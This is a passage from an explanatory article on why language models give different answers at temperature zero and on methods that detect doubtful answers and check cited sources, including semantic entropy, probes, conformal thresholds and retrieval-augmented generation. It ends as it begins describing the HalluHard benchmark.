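da Silveira, Vega Centeno Olivera and colleagues, in *Dissecting Non-Determinism in Large Language Models*, treat sensitivity to wording and randomness as separate problems. "What is Kalai's birthday?" and "When was Kalai born?" are different inputs, so a perfectly repeatable model could always answer 3 July to one and 15 June to the other. Both dates would be wrong.

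Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Determinism of “Deterministic” LLM System Settings in Hosted Environments*, measured both repeatability and accuracy. In February 2025, they ran five models on eight multiple-choice tasks through commercial services, with T = 0 and a fixed seed. Each model did each task ten times with worked examples in the prompt and ten times without. The table shows four of the 80 combinations of model, task and prompt type.

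| Model and task | Worked examples | Same text in all ten runs | Same answer in all ten runs | Median accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, geometric shapes | No | 91.6% | 91.6% | 15.2% |
| GPT-4o, humorous titles | Yes | 0% | 95.2% | 90.8% |
| GPT-4o, college mathematics | Yes | 0% | 50.0% | 69.0% |
| Mixtral 8x7B, college mathematics | Yes | 0% | 7.0% | 31.5% |

GPT-3.5 Turbo was repeatable but rarely correct when naming a shape from the code that draws it, scoring only a little better than guessing among the ten options. When GPT-4o had to pick out a joke version of a band or film title, it never produced the same text ten times, but it nearly always chose the same answer, which was usually right.

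### How a busy server changes a token

The variation begins with rounding. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds 1,000 and 4 first, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and the same happens when it adds the other 4. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Real chips keep more digits, but the result can still depend on the order. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, gives an example with eight numbers that should add up to exactly zero. Adding them in 10,000 random orders produced 102 different totals, all very close to zero.

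Rounding would not matter if numbers were always added in the same order. Software for running language models rarely uses operations whose result depends on which core of a graphics chip (GPU) finishes first. Thinking Machines Lab rejects the common explanation that the order changes because a GPU's many cores finish in an unpredictable order. It repeated the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU and got exactly the same result each time.

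The order in which the server adds numbers depends on the batch size, which is how many requests it processes together. When the batch is large, each core can do a whole sum by itself, but a small batch would leave some cores idle, so the software may split one sum among several cores and combine their partial totals. Adding the same numbers in a different order may change the last digits of a logit. The server would produce the same output if given exactly the same set of requests, but each user controls only one of those requests and cannot see the others.

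Usually the change makes no difference, because one token's logit is well above the rest. But suppose two tokens have logits of 14.2031 and 14.2029, and a different order of addition raises the second by 0.0003. At T = 1, this would change each token's probability by less than a hundredth of a percentage point, but at T = 0 the model picks the second token instead of the first. The rest of the text then follows from that token.

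Longer answers have more points where the top candidate tokens are nearly tied. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that changing the batch size, the number of GPUs or the GPU version can significantly alter a model's responses. The effect is especially strong in reasoning models, where a rounding difference in an early token can change the chain of reasoning and sometimes the final answer.

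### A thousand answers about Richard Feynman

Thinking Machines Lab gave Qwen3-235B-A22B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at T = 0, generating 1,000 tokens each time. The model produced 80 distinct texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times.

All 1,000 texts were identical for the first 102 tokens, which included Feynman's date of birth. At the 103rd token, 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". Both are true, since Queens is part of the city. Those 8 texts can account for at most 8 of the 80 versions, so the other 992 must have split into at least 72 versions later. The experiment did not test whether any later differences were factual.

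The company then replaced the kernels, the small programs that do the arithmetic, with "batch-invariant" ones that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. Normalisation, matrix multiplication and attention all needed changing. Attention, which combines information from earlier tokens, was the hardest. Standard software might divide 1,000 earlier tokens into four pieces of 250 when the server has spare cores, and into a different number when it does not. The new version always uses pieces of 256 tokens, so 1,000 tokens become three pieces of 256 and one of 232. With these kernels, all 1,000 texts about Feynman were identical.

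In a mixture-of-experts model, a router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks, called experts. If two experts have nearly equal scores, a rounding difference could send a token to a different expert and change the later arithmetic much more than rounding alone would. *An Empirical Study of the Non-determinism of ChatGPT in Code Generation* (2023) found that ChatGPT's code varied even at T = 0, and lists this design among several unproven explanations. The Qwen model in the Feynman experiment uses this design, but its output stopped varying once the order of addition was fixed. Routing can therefore magnify rounding differences, but it did not cause any variation by itself in that test. Commercial services may handle routing differently, and how much variation it adds there is unknown.

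### The cost in speed

Batch-invariant kernels are slower because they can't switch to the fastest method for each batch size. Thinking Machines Lab timed 1,000 short answers from Qwen3-8B on one GPU. The standard version of vLLM, a widely used program for running models on servers, took 26 seconds. The first batch-invariant version took 55 seconds, and one with improved attention took 42.

SGLang, a similar program, added its own version the same month. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports tests in which Qwen3-8B answered prompts 50 times in varying batches. Normal mode gave up to 18 different outputs per test, while deterministic mode gave only one in every test. The slowdown averaged 34 per cent with the two faster versions of the attention software. LMSYS recommended deterministic mode mainly for debugging and reproducing results.

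Requests for deterministic output can also slow the server for other users. *LLM-42* (2026) reports a test in which a single such request forced the whole batch through the slower kernels and cut the server's output by 56 per cent, to about 415 tokens per second. *CoRun* (2026) proposes a faster method. Most standard kernels give a token the same result wherever it sits in a batch, provided the batch has the same shape, so a server can control the shape through scheduling and padding and keep its faster kernels.

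A server with invariant kernels may still give different answers to the same prompt. *Vosti* (2026) points out that servers split long prompts into chunks, reuse stored results from earlier text, and draft several tokens ahead before checking them. Any of these can change the calculation.

vLLM and SGLang both now offer repeatable output as an option. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* describes the feature as beta and lists the models its developers have verified it on, including the mixture-of-experts models DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-OSS-120B. SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* also includes a mixture-of-experts example, although the first release supported only models without experts. According to vLLM's *Reproducibility*, results are repeatable only on the same hardware and the same version of vLLM.

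### Differences in accuracy between runs

Few users would care about a difference like "Queens" versus "New York City", but Atil and colleagues found larger effects. On some tasks, a model's accuracy differed by 5 to 15 percentage points between its best and worst runs. Temperature usually changes the error rate by only one or two points, so comparing two temperatures with one run of each may measure mostly noise.

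They also report a gap of about 70 points. For Mixtral on college mathematics, at least one of the ten runs was right on 75 per cent of the questions, but all ten were right on only 3 per cent. No single run scored 75 or 3 per cent. The gap is the share of questions that the model answered correctly in some runs and incorrectly in others.

Atil and colleagues could not see the providers' servers, so they could only speculate about the cause. When they ran Llama 3 8B on their own GPU without the usual speed optimizations, its output did not vary, which fits the batch-size explanation. They also found that longer outputs varied more, and they suggest limiting the length. This may be partly because harder questions need longer answers, in which case cutting the answers short would not help.

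Their models are now old, and newer ones may vary less in accuracy. In *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025), GPT-5 wrote test cases for 43 software requirements three times, with a success rate close to 96 per cent each time. For 33 requirements, it produced the same number of valid test cases in every run, although the cases could differ. Three runs of one task are limited evidence, but they show that overall accuracy can stay about the same while the text changes.

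### What a seed fixes

With the same seed, a program gets the same sequence of random numbers, so if the model's probabilities are also the same, it picks the same tokens even at T = 1. But a seed does not fix the probabilities. Suppose a token is chosen whenever the random number is below 0.6004. If a different batch size moves that boundary to 0.6002, a draw of 0.6003 gives a different token. At T = 0 there is no random draw, so a seed has almost no effect, and the models that Atil and colleagues tested varied even with a seed set.

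SGLang combines seeds with batch-invariant kernels. It uses the seed to compute random noise for each token, adds the noise to the logits and picks the token with the highest total. The formula for the noise ensures that each token is picked according to its probability. A developer can then use ten seeds to get ten samples and reproduce each one exactly.

*Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) argues against deterministic inference as a goal and for keeping the variation in a model's output. This objection is reasonable if "deterministic" means returning one answer per question, since that hides any alternatives to which the model assigns nearly the same probability. It is weaker against a system that can produce varied answers and repeat each of them on request.

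Commercial services do not guarantee identical outputs, even when the customer sets a seed. OpenAI's *Reproducible outputs with the seed parameter* calls the seed a "best effort" and states that matching requests will "mostly" give identical outputs. Microsoft's *Reproducible output* warns that some variation is not uncommon even with the same seed, especially when the customer allows longer answers. In *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, a user on OpenAI's forum reported that OpenAI had deprecated the seed in one of its interfaces and left it out of a newer one. Customers may also be unable to set T = 0. According to OpenRouter, which passes requests to many companies' models, Claude Opus 4.7 ignores the temperature setting.

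Neither setting protects a customer from changes the provider makes. OpenAI attaches a code called a system fingerprint to responses, which changes when the company updates the numerical configuration of its servers. This may happen a few times a year, and a customer who records the fingerprint can at least detect it. If a provider replaces a model but keeps the product name, the same prompt will produce different probabilities, and an old answer may be impossible to reproduce.

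### When repeatability matters

Repeatability is most useful for debugging. If a developer edits a program and its output changes, they need to know whether the edit caused the change or the server was busier. Repeatability also helps in reinforcement learning, where the software that generates answers and the software that trains on them should compute the same probabilities. In one experiment by Thinking Machines Lab, rounding differences between the two contributed to a collapse in the model's reward partway through training. Making the probabilities match exactly prevented the collapse, but so did a standard statistical correction. vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch* reports that exact matching made training 2.4 times slower.

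For an audit, the most important step is to save the original prompt and output, because a later rerun may differ. An auditor who can reproduce the run exactly can also test what would have happened if one detail of the prompt had been different. That requires the same model, settings, software version and hardware, which few customers of a commercial service can obtain.

Regression tests check that a change has not broken something that used to work. A test that requires identical text will fail when "Queens, New York" becomes "New York City". In *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024) therefore suggest tests that tolerate variation. They also warn that small instabilities compound. If a system makes four decisions in a row, each is 95 per cent stable, and failures are independent, all four will come out as expected about 81 per cent of the time.

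Running the tests in deterministic mode removes this noise but can hide a fault. If the live service uses the faster standard kernels, some customers will receive answers that the tests never produced.

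## Detecting doubtful answers and withholding them

Differences between runs make testing harder, but they are also evidence about what a model knows. When DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays for Kalai, the disagreement was reason enough to distrust all three. A system can use such evidence to compute a score of doubt for each answer, then show the answer only if the score is low enough. The two-answer check that Kalai and colleagues tried on SimpleQA was a minimal version of this method.

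### Scores from a single answer

The score that requires the least extra computation uses the token probabilities, which the model computes anyway. *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) explains why these might help detect doubtful answers. After "Lionel Messi is a", a model gives "footballer" most of the probability. After "John Smith is a", it spreads the probability over many professions, and whichever one it samples is likely to be wrong.

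A program can score a sentence by averaging −ln p over its tokens, where p is each token's probability, or by taking the largest value. Suppose a ten-token sentence has nine tokens with a probability of 99 per cent and a year with a probability of 5 per cent. Its average is 0.31, about the same as for a sentence whose ten tokens all have a probability of 73 per cent. The largest value separates the two sentences much better, because it is 3.0 for the first and 0.31 for the second.

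Both scores mix uncertainty about facts with uncertainty about wording. A model may have little uncertainty about where Feynman was born and still split its probability between "Queens, New York" and "New York City". Tuned models also tend to give wrong answers high probabilities, and some commercial services don't reveal token probabilities.

Another option is to ask the model how sure it is. The number it writes may be useless, as it was for the model that Damani and colleagues trained with ordinary rewards. P(True), a method from *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, instead uses the probability the model gives to the token that means "true" when it is shown a question and a proposed answer and asked whether the answer is true.

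### Comparing repeated answers

SelfCheckGPT needs only the text of a model's answers. It takes a main answer at temperature 0 and draws 20 more at temperature 1. For each sentence in the main answer, it prompts a model to judge whether each of the 20 samples supports it. The sentence's score is the average of these judgments, with "yes" counted as 0, "no" as 1 and anything else as 0.5. If 17 samples support a sentence and 3 do not, it scores 0.15.

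Manakul and colleagues tested this on 238 passages that GPT-3 wrote in the style of Wikipedia, mostly about people. Annotators checked all 1,908 sentences and found something false in 73 per cent of them. The researchers measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the share of flagged sentences that are false, averaged over every threshold from strict to lax. Flagging sentences at random would score 73.

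| Score of doubt | Any false sentence | Wholly invented sentence in a partly true passage |
|---|---|---|
| Random flags | 73.0 | 29.7 |
| Average token probability | 83.2 | 38.9 |
| Least likely token | 87.5 | 35.9 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 93.4 | 53.2 |

The figure of 93.4 is inflated because most of the sentences were false to begin with. On the harder task in the last column, SelfCheckGPT still did best, but many of its flags would have been false alarms. Most of the benefit came from the first few samples. With 4 samples instead of 20, the correlation between SelfCheckGPT's passage-level scores and the annotators' ratings fell only from 0.78 to 0.76.

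The usual procedure became to draw the main answer at a low temperature and the comparison answers at a higher one. *SAC3* (2023) describes it as typical, and *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026) uses it with a simpler version of SelfCheckGPT that compares words rather than meanings.

### Semantic entropy

In 2023, Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar proposed semantic entropy, which measures how evenly a model's answers are spread over different meanings. The best-known test of it is *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, which Farquhar, Gal, Kuhn and Jannik Kossen published in *Nature* in June 2024.

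1. Sample ten answers to the question at T = 1.
2. Put the first answer in a group of its own. Compare each later answer with one member of every existing group. If each of the two implies the other, given the question, add the new answer to that group. If it matches no group, start a new one.
3. Estimate the probability p of each meaning, most simply as the group's share of the ten answers.
4. Compute the entropy, −Σ p ln p, over the groups.

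If the ten answers fall into groups of 5, 3 and 2, the entropy is:

−(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2) = 0.347 + 0.361 + 0.322 = 1.03 nats

A nat is the unit of entropy when the formula uses natural logarithms. If all ten answers agree, the only group has a probability of 1, and the entropy is 0. If all ten differ, the entropy is ln 10, or about 2.30 nats, the maximum for ten samples. Ten samples therefore can't show whether a model is choosing among a few dozen dates or all 365.

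Grouping answers by meaning excludes uncertainty about wording from the entropy. Suppose a model is asked for the capital of France and gives "Paris" 40 per cent of the probability, "It's Paris" 35 per cent and "The capital is Paris" 25 per cent. The entropy of the exact texts is 1.08 nats, higher than in the example with three meanings, but the semantic entropy is 0 because all three answers mean the same thing.

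The grouping can also go wrong. When the researchers asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, Llama 2 sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". These answers are compatible, but a year doesn't imply a particular day, so the program separated them and flagged a correct answer as a likely confabulation.

The *Nature* study tested six models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Without source documents, the models answered trivia, general knowledge and life sciences questions, questions people typed into Google, and mathematics word problems. The table gives the average AUROC (0.5 is chance) over the 30 combinations of model and question set.

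| Score of doubt | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 |
| P(True) | 0.698 |
| Entropy of the exact texts | 0.691 |
| Classifier trained on internal activations | 0.687 |

Semantic entropy was the best of the four, but it would still rank a right answer as more doubtful than a wrong one about a fifth of the time. Some of those failures are errors it is not designed to catch. It can detect only errors that vary from one sample to the next, but the test counted every wrong answer, including misconceptions that a model repeats consistently.

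Long answers need an extra step, because two biographies may differ simply because they cover different parts of a life. The researchers split GPT-4's biographies of 21 people into 150 claims and had a model write questions that each claim would answer. They then had GPT-4 answer each question three more times and computed the entropy of those answers together with the original claim. This method detected false claims better than P(True) or asking GPT-4 whether a claim was likely to be true.

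All of these methods take more computation than generating a single answer. In *Decoding Memories*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025) report that repeated sampling often takes 5 to 10 times as much. Samples frequently begin with the same words, such as "The capital of Brazil is", so their method stores the calculations for that text and reuses them. It can also make the samples overlap more by lowering the temperature for words that carry little information. They report that the method speeds up generation by up to three times without making detection worse.

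### The temperature of the samples

At T = 0, every sample is the same text, apart from variations caused by server load. The entropy is then zero for every question, whether or not the model has learned the answer. The program must sample at a temperature above zero to draw other answers to which the model gives some probability.

A very high temperature causes the opposite problem, because answers vary even for well-known facts. The table gives the exact semantic entropy for two of the invented cases from the earlier explanation of temperature. At T = 1, the three possible answers have probabilities of 90, 5 and 5 per cent for the known fact, and 40, 35 and 25 per cent for the doubtful one.

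| Temperature | Known fact | Doubtful fact | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.04 | 1.03 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 0.39 | 1.08 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.85 | 1.09 | 0.24 |

In this example, a temperature of 0.5 separates the two questions better than a temperature of 1. But if the model gave one wrong answer 85 per cent of the probability, samples taken at a low temperature would rarely include the alternatives. The best temperature depends on how a model's probabilities are spread for right and wrong answers, which varies between subjects.

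*From Tokens to Semantics* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) tested a detector that combines token probabilities and meanings, using temperatures of 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 1.0 and 1.2. On HotpotQA, the AUROC was highest at 1.2 (0.706, compared with 0.634 at 0.5). As the temperature rose, the share of questions on which all ten samples had the same meaning fell from 89 to 79 per cent, so there was more disagreement between samples to measure.

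On AmbigQA, the AUROC peaked at 0.700 at a temperature of 0.5 and fell to 0.461, worse than chance, at 1.2. AmbigQA consists of ambiguous questions, such as how many people sit on a criminal jury, to which 6, 7, 12 and 15 are all acceptable answers. More variation in the answers to such questions may only produce more of the right ones. Each set had about 200 questions, so some of these changes may also be noise. The *Nature* study, which used a temperature of 1, did not find its results particularly sensitive to how it drew the samples.

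### Classifiers that read activations

A probe is a small classifier that predicts from a model's internal activations whether an answer is wrong. Running it takes almost no extra computation, but training it requires access to the activations and a set of answers already marked as right or wrong.

The evidence on how well probes work is mixed. In the *Nature* study, a probe did worse than semantic entropy even on the kind of questions it had trained on, and worse still on other kinds. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, got much better results with a small neural network that used the model's most informative layer. On errors that varied between samples, it beat semantic entropy in six of eight comparisons when the training and test questions came from the same set, and in five of eight when they came from different sets. The probe in the *Nature* study was a simpler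 classifier that used only the final layer, so its low score probably underestimates how well errors can be detected from activations.

Tan and colleagues' two sets both contained short factual questions, on science and trivia, so switching between them is a mild test of transfer to a new subject. Vaddi and Vaddi's classifiers, built from individual neurons, did little better than chance when the new subject was very different from the old one. A developer who relies on a probe therefore needs labeled examples that resemble the questions users will ask.

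### False beliefs that repeat

Suppose a model gives 90 per cent of its probability to a false answer and 5 per cent to each of two others, one of which is right. Its semantic entropy at T = 1 is 0.39 nats, the same as for the known fact in the table above. Entropy depends on how evenly the probability is spread, not on which answer is true, so an answer that the model always gives has zero entropy even if it is false.

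Tan and colleagues call an error self-consistent if the model's answer at T = 0 is wrong and 15 samples at T = 0.5 all have the same meaning as that answer. They counted such errors in nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly. Repeated sampling therefore misses a larger share of the errors in larger models.

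They then tested detectors on four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The table gives the range of AUROC across the four models and two question sets.

| Detector | Errors that vary | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probe, trained on the other set | 0.86–0.92 | 0.69–0.79 |
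| Probe, trained on the same set | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| Same probe plus a second model | 0.89–0.98 | 0.81–0.93 |

Semantic entropy was bound to fail here because Tan and colleagues selected errors that did not vary. It often did worse than chance because right answers sometimes vary a little, which made them look more doubtful than the wrong ones. More informatively, every other method also got worse, even the probes. The probes' decline suggests that a consistent error resembles knowledge inside the model as well as in its output.

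The method in the last row uses activations from a different model that reads the same question and answer. This helps because different models often make different errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6 per cent of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors.

Part of the improvement comes from the second model's greater knowledge. When Qwen2.5-72B checked answers from a version a tenth its size, the best combination gave the smaller model's activations no weight. But a second model with only 3 billion parameters also helped a little, raising the AUROC from 0.825 to 0.845 when it came from another model family.

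Pawar and colleagues report rates for newer models and more varied tasks, drawing ten samples for most tasks. Among the questions that a model got wrong, the share whose samples all fell into one group ranged from 39 per cent for AmbigQA to 99 per cent for summaries of financial texts. The higher rate probably overestimates repeated errors, because their program grouped answers by overall similarity and did not check whether each implied the other. Two summaries that differed only in one number could therefore count as the same.

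### Combining words and meanings

Pawar and colleagues at the bank BNY looked for signs of doubt in the token probabilities when all the samples agreed in meaning. In six of seven sets of tasks, the typical wrong answer showed more doubt in its tokens than the typical right one. But depending on the set, between 21 and 56 per cent of the wrong answers showed less doubt than the typical right one. Token probabilities can therefore catch some, but not all, of the errors that semantic entropy misses.

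The researchers compared 13 detectors on four models. The table gives the AUROC of four detectors on answers from GPT-5.4. It omits the seventh set, which had only 30 questions.

| Task | Semantic entropy | Similarity without groups | Variation in token probabilities | Trained combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance and law questions from AA-Omniscience | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| AmbigQA | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
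| HotpotQA | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Questions about a short passage | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| Financial summaries | 0.49 | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| Amounts on handwritten cheques | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.81 |

Semantic entropy scored far below its 2024 average of 0.790, and on half of these tasks it was no better than chance. The grouping explains part of the drop. The measure in the second column compares the same samples for similarity without grouping them, and it did much better on summaries and cheques. A single changed digit matters on a cheque but hardly affects how similar two answers are, so grouping the answers discarded the difference. Grouping isn't the only cause, since the measure without groups scored only 0.47 on GPT-4.1-mini's summaries.

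The trained combination is a classifier that learns from both the meanings and the token probabilities of all the samples. Versions of it were best or joint best in 11 of the 26 combinations of model and task, and within 0.05 of the best in 20 of them. Like a probe, it needs labelled examples from the same task, but it doesn't need access to activations. The simpler scores did nearly as well on some tasks without such examples.

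These results don't establish a clear winner, because on every task the leading method's margin of error overlapped with that of at least one other. Some detectors may also have learned to judge answers by their length, which was the strongest signal on the questions about short passages, probably because right answers there are short phrases copied from the text. Such a detector would be of little use on other kinds of questions.

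### Voting chooses an answer

Majority voting also uses repeated samples, but to choose an answer, while a detector estimates whether an answer can be trusted. Voting returns only the most common answer, so the user can't tell whether ten samples all agreed or split 5, 3 and 2. Semantic entropy is 0 in the first case and 1.03 in the second.

Voting can improve accuracy, as it did on complex reasoning in earlier work cited by Manakul and colleagues. If there are two possible answers and each sample is right 60 per cent of the time, the majority of five independent samples is right about 68 per cent of the time. But if each sample is right only 40 per cent of the time, voting lowers accuracy to about 32 per cent. Voting makes the model's most likely answer even more likely to be chosen, much as lowering the temperature does.

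A system can sample several answers to the same question, take the majority answer, and withhold it when too few samples agree. Nakkiran and colleagues used the share of samples that agree as their measure of confidence. Like semantic entropy, this measure is unreliable when a model repeats a misconception, because the samples then agree on a wrong answer.

### Setting the threshold

Because a score of 1.03 nats is not itself a probability of error, a developer has to measure how often answers with similar scores are wrong. This requires running the model on questions with known answers, sorting its answers by score, and counting the errors in each score range. The threshold for withholding an answer then depends on how harmful wrong answers and missing answers are.

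Suppose a right answer has no penalty, a wrong answer has a penalty of W and a withheld answer has a penalty of A, perhaps because a member of staff has to deal with the question. If an answer has a probability p of being right, the average penalty for showing it is (1 − p) × W. The system should show the answer when that is less than A, that is, when the chance of error, 1 − p, is below A/W. The t/(1 − t) penalty for tests follows the same logic.

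The table uses invented figures for 1,000 questions, of which the model can answer 720 correctly. Coverage is the share of questions that the system answers, starting with those whose answers are least doubtful. Each withheld answer costs £5.

| Coverage | Right answers shown | Wrong answers shown | Error rate of shown answers | Total cost if an error costs £20 | Total cost if an error costs £50 |
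|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 720 | 280 | 28% | £5,600 | £14,000 |
| 80% | 670 | 130 | 16% | £3,600 | £7,500 |
| 60% | 550 | 50 | 8% | £3,000 | £4,500 |
| 40% | 380 | 20 | 5% | £3,400 | £4,000 |

Of these four options, 60 per cent coverage is cheapest if an error costs £20, and 40 per cent is cheapest if it costs £50. In the £50 case, the system should show an answer only if its chance of error is below 10 per cent. The 200 answers that the system adds between 40 and 60 per cent coverage include 30 errors, or 15 per cent, so showing them costs more than withholding them, even though the average error rate at 60 per cent coverage is 8 per cent.

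Withholding doubtful answers reduces errors but also loses right answers. At 40 per cent coverage, the system withholds 340 answers that would have been right and still shows 20 errors that scored low for doubt. If those errors are repeated misconceptions, lowering the threshold further may remove more right answers without removing the errors.

The *Nature* study summarises this trade-off with rejection accuracy, the accuracy of the answers that remain after a system withholds the most doubtful ones. On GPT-4's biographies, semantic entropy gave the highest rejection accuracy until the system had withheld a fifth of the claims, after which P(True) was slightly better. The best detector can therefore depend on how many answers a developer is willing to withhold.

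Pawar and colleagues begin with the number of false alarms that reviewers can handle. They let a detector flag between 1 and 15 per cent of right answers and measured how many wrong ones it caught. Raising the limit from 5 to 15 per cent caught substantially more errors on the finance and law questions. On the financial summaries it caught hardly any more, so reviewers would do extra work for almost no benefit.

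### Conformal methods

A threshold that works on one set of test questions may do so partly by luck. Conformal methods account for this by choosing the threshold to guarantee a limit on some kind of error, regardless of how good the score is.

For example, a developer may want to show no more than 5 per cent of a model's wrong answers. The developer collects 99 wrong answers as a calibration set, scores each for doubt and sets the threshold at the fifth-lowest score. The system then shows a new answer only if its score is below that threshold. If a new wrong answer comes from the same source as the other 99, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. The chance that it lands in the lowest five, and is therefore shown, is 5 per cent. In general, with n wrong answers and a permitted rate of α, the threshold is the k-th lowest score, where k is α × (n + 1), rounded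 down.

This limits the share of wrong answers that the system shows, but it does not limit the error rate among the answers shown. If a model is wrong on 30 per cent of questions, at most 1.5 per cent of all questions should lead to a visible error. But if the system shows answers to only 10 per cent of questions, up to 15 per cent of those answers could be wrong.

The guarantee holds even with a poor score, but the system can become useless. In Pawar and colleagues' tests on AmbigQA, 39 per cent of the wrong answers had all their samples in one group, and therefore a semantic entropy of zero. The fifth-lowest score among 99 such wrong answers would almost certainly be zero. Since no score can be below zero, the system would meet the guarantee by never answering.

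Conformal methods can also produce a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90 per cent. For a question about the target of sotorasib, the set might be KRAS G12C and KRAS G12D. A set with one member is a confident answer, and a large set amounts to an abstention. For free-text answers, the program usually has to build the set from the model's samples. If the samples lack the right answer for more than 10 per cent of questions, sets built from them cannot contain it 90 per cent of the time.

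The guarantee also holds only on average. Different calibration sets give different thresholds, and with only 99 wrong answers, about one set in twenty would give a threshold that lets through more than 9 per cent of errors instead of 5. More calibration data reduces this risk. The rate can also differ between subjects. A system that shows 1 per cent of its errors about geography and 9 per cent of its errors about medicine still meets a 5 per cent limit overall if the two kinds of error are equally common.

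The most serious weakness is the assumption that new questions come from the same source as the calibration set. Suppose a developer calibrates a system on general trivia, but customers ask about obscure tax rulings. If the model repeats more misconceptions about tax, 20 per cent of its wrong answers might score below the threshold and be shown, four times as many as the guarantee allows. The developer could not tell this from the output. Statisticians can correct for a change in the mix of questions if they know how it has changed, but a developer often learns that only by collecting and marking customers' questions.

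Replacing the model has a similar effect, because the calibration scores came from the old one. In Pawar and colleagues' tests on cheques, the AUROC of the similarity measure without groups was 0.58 for GPT-4.1-mini and 0.77 for GPT-5.4. Even an upgrade that makes answers more accurate can change how the scores are distributed, so the developer has to mark a new set of answers and choose the threshold again.

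## Supplying sources and checking answers against them

Comparing a model's answers with a document can expose a misconception that the model repeats every time, which comparing the answers with one another cannot do. Retrieval-augmented generation supplies such documents in the prompt, and a separate check can then compare the finished answer with them. Search removes most errors on short factual questions, but in longer answers models often cite real sources for claims that those sources do not contain.

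### From a question to a cited answer

Suppose an employee asks a company's assistant how much notice to give before parental leave. The current staff handbook requires 12 weeks, but a manager may accept less in an emergency. The previous edition required 8 weeks.

The system first has to decide whether to search. Some products search for every question, while others leave the decision to the model, which may answer from memory if the subject seems familiar.

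Next, the program turns the question into a search. Keyword search ranks passages by the words they share with the query, so it may miss the rule if the handbook calls it "family leave". Embedding search converts the query and each passage into lists of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. It usually ranks passages by cosine similarity:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

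Here a and b are the two lists, a · b is the sum of the products of their matching numbers, and |a| is the square root of the sum of the squares of the numbers in a. Real lists have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but if each had only two, a query of (0.8, 0.6) would have a similarity of 0.96 to a passage at (0.6, 0.8) and 0.80 to one at (1, 0).

A ranking always has a top result, even if nothing relevant exists. If the handbook had no rule on parental leave, the program might return the notice period for resignations, and the model might present that as the answer. A minimum similarity score helps only partly, because a passage can match the question's subject without answering it. The model also has to detect that the answer is missing, and in Roig's tests the median model invented one about a quarter of the time.

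The program usually cuts long documents into passages before searching them. If a cut falls between the 12-week rule and the exception for emergencies, the model may receive only the rule. The program may also choose the wrong edition, since the two passages differ by a single number. The answer "8 weeks" would then match its source but be wrong, so checking it against that source would not reveal the error.

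Adding more passages to the prompt makes it more likely to contain the right one, but Roig found that fabrication also tends to increase with prompt length. The model may then ignore the right passage and give a figure it learned in training. It may also use the passage but add to it, for example by telling the employee to give 12 weeks' notice "in writing". Many employers do require written notice, so the model is likely to generate this addition and a reader would find it hard to notice. Tamber, Bao and colleagues report in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* that models still frequently add unsupported information or contradict their sources, even when the passages are relevant.

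Finally, the model cites its source. Citations are generated text, so when the model writes out titles and page numbers, it can invent them. Many systems avoid this by numbering the passages and having the model output only the number, which the program converts into a link. Nearly every link then leads to a real document, but the model can still attach a link to a sentence the document does not support.

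### How much search helps with short answers

In tests by Kalai and colleagues, GPT-5 without search answered about half of SimpleQA's questions correctly. *HalluHard* cites scores of 95.1 per cent for GPT-5 with reasoning and web search, and 90 per cent for the older GPT-4o Search Preview. An estimated 3 per cent of SimpleQA's questions are faulty, so there is little left to gain on this test.

Results from Google's tests of factual accuracy point in the same direction. The table uses scores published in Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy*.

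| Model | From memory | With web search | Faithful to a supplied document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4% | 83.8% | 69.0% |
| GPT-5 | 55.8% | 77.7% | 69.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.6% | 73.2% | 62.1% |

The models differ much less with search than without it, as one would expect if search makes up for facts a model has not learned. But the columns come from separate sets of questions, so the differences between them do not measure the effect of search alone. The last column is more worrying, because these models were given the right document and still failed the test about a third of the time.

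### Longer answers with citations

A SimpleQA question has one short answer, which a search result may contain word for word. *HalluHard*, by researchers at EPFL in Switzerland and at institutes in Tübingen, asks for explanations instead. It has 950 opening questions:

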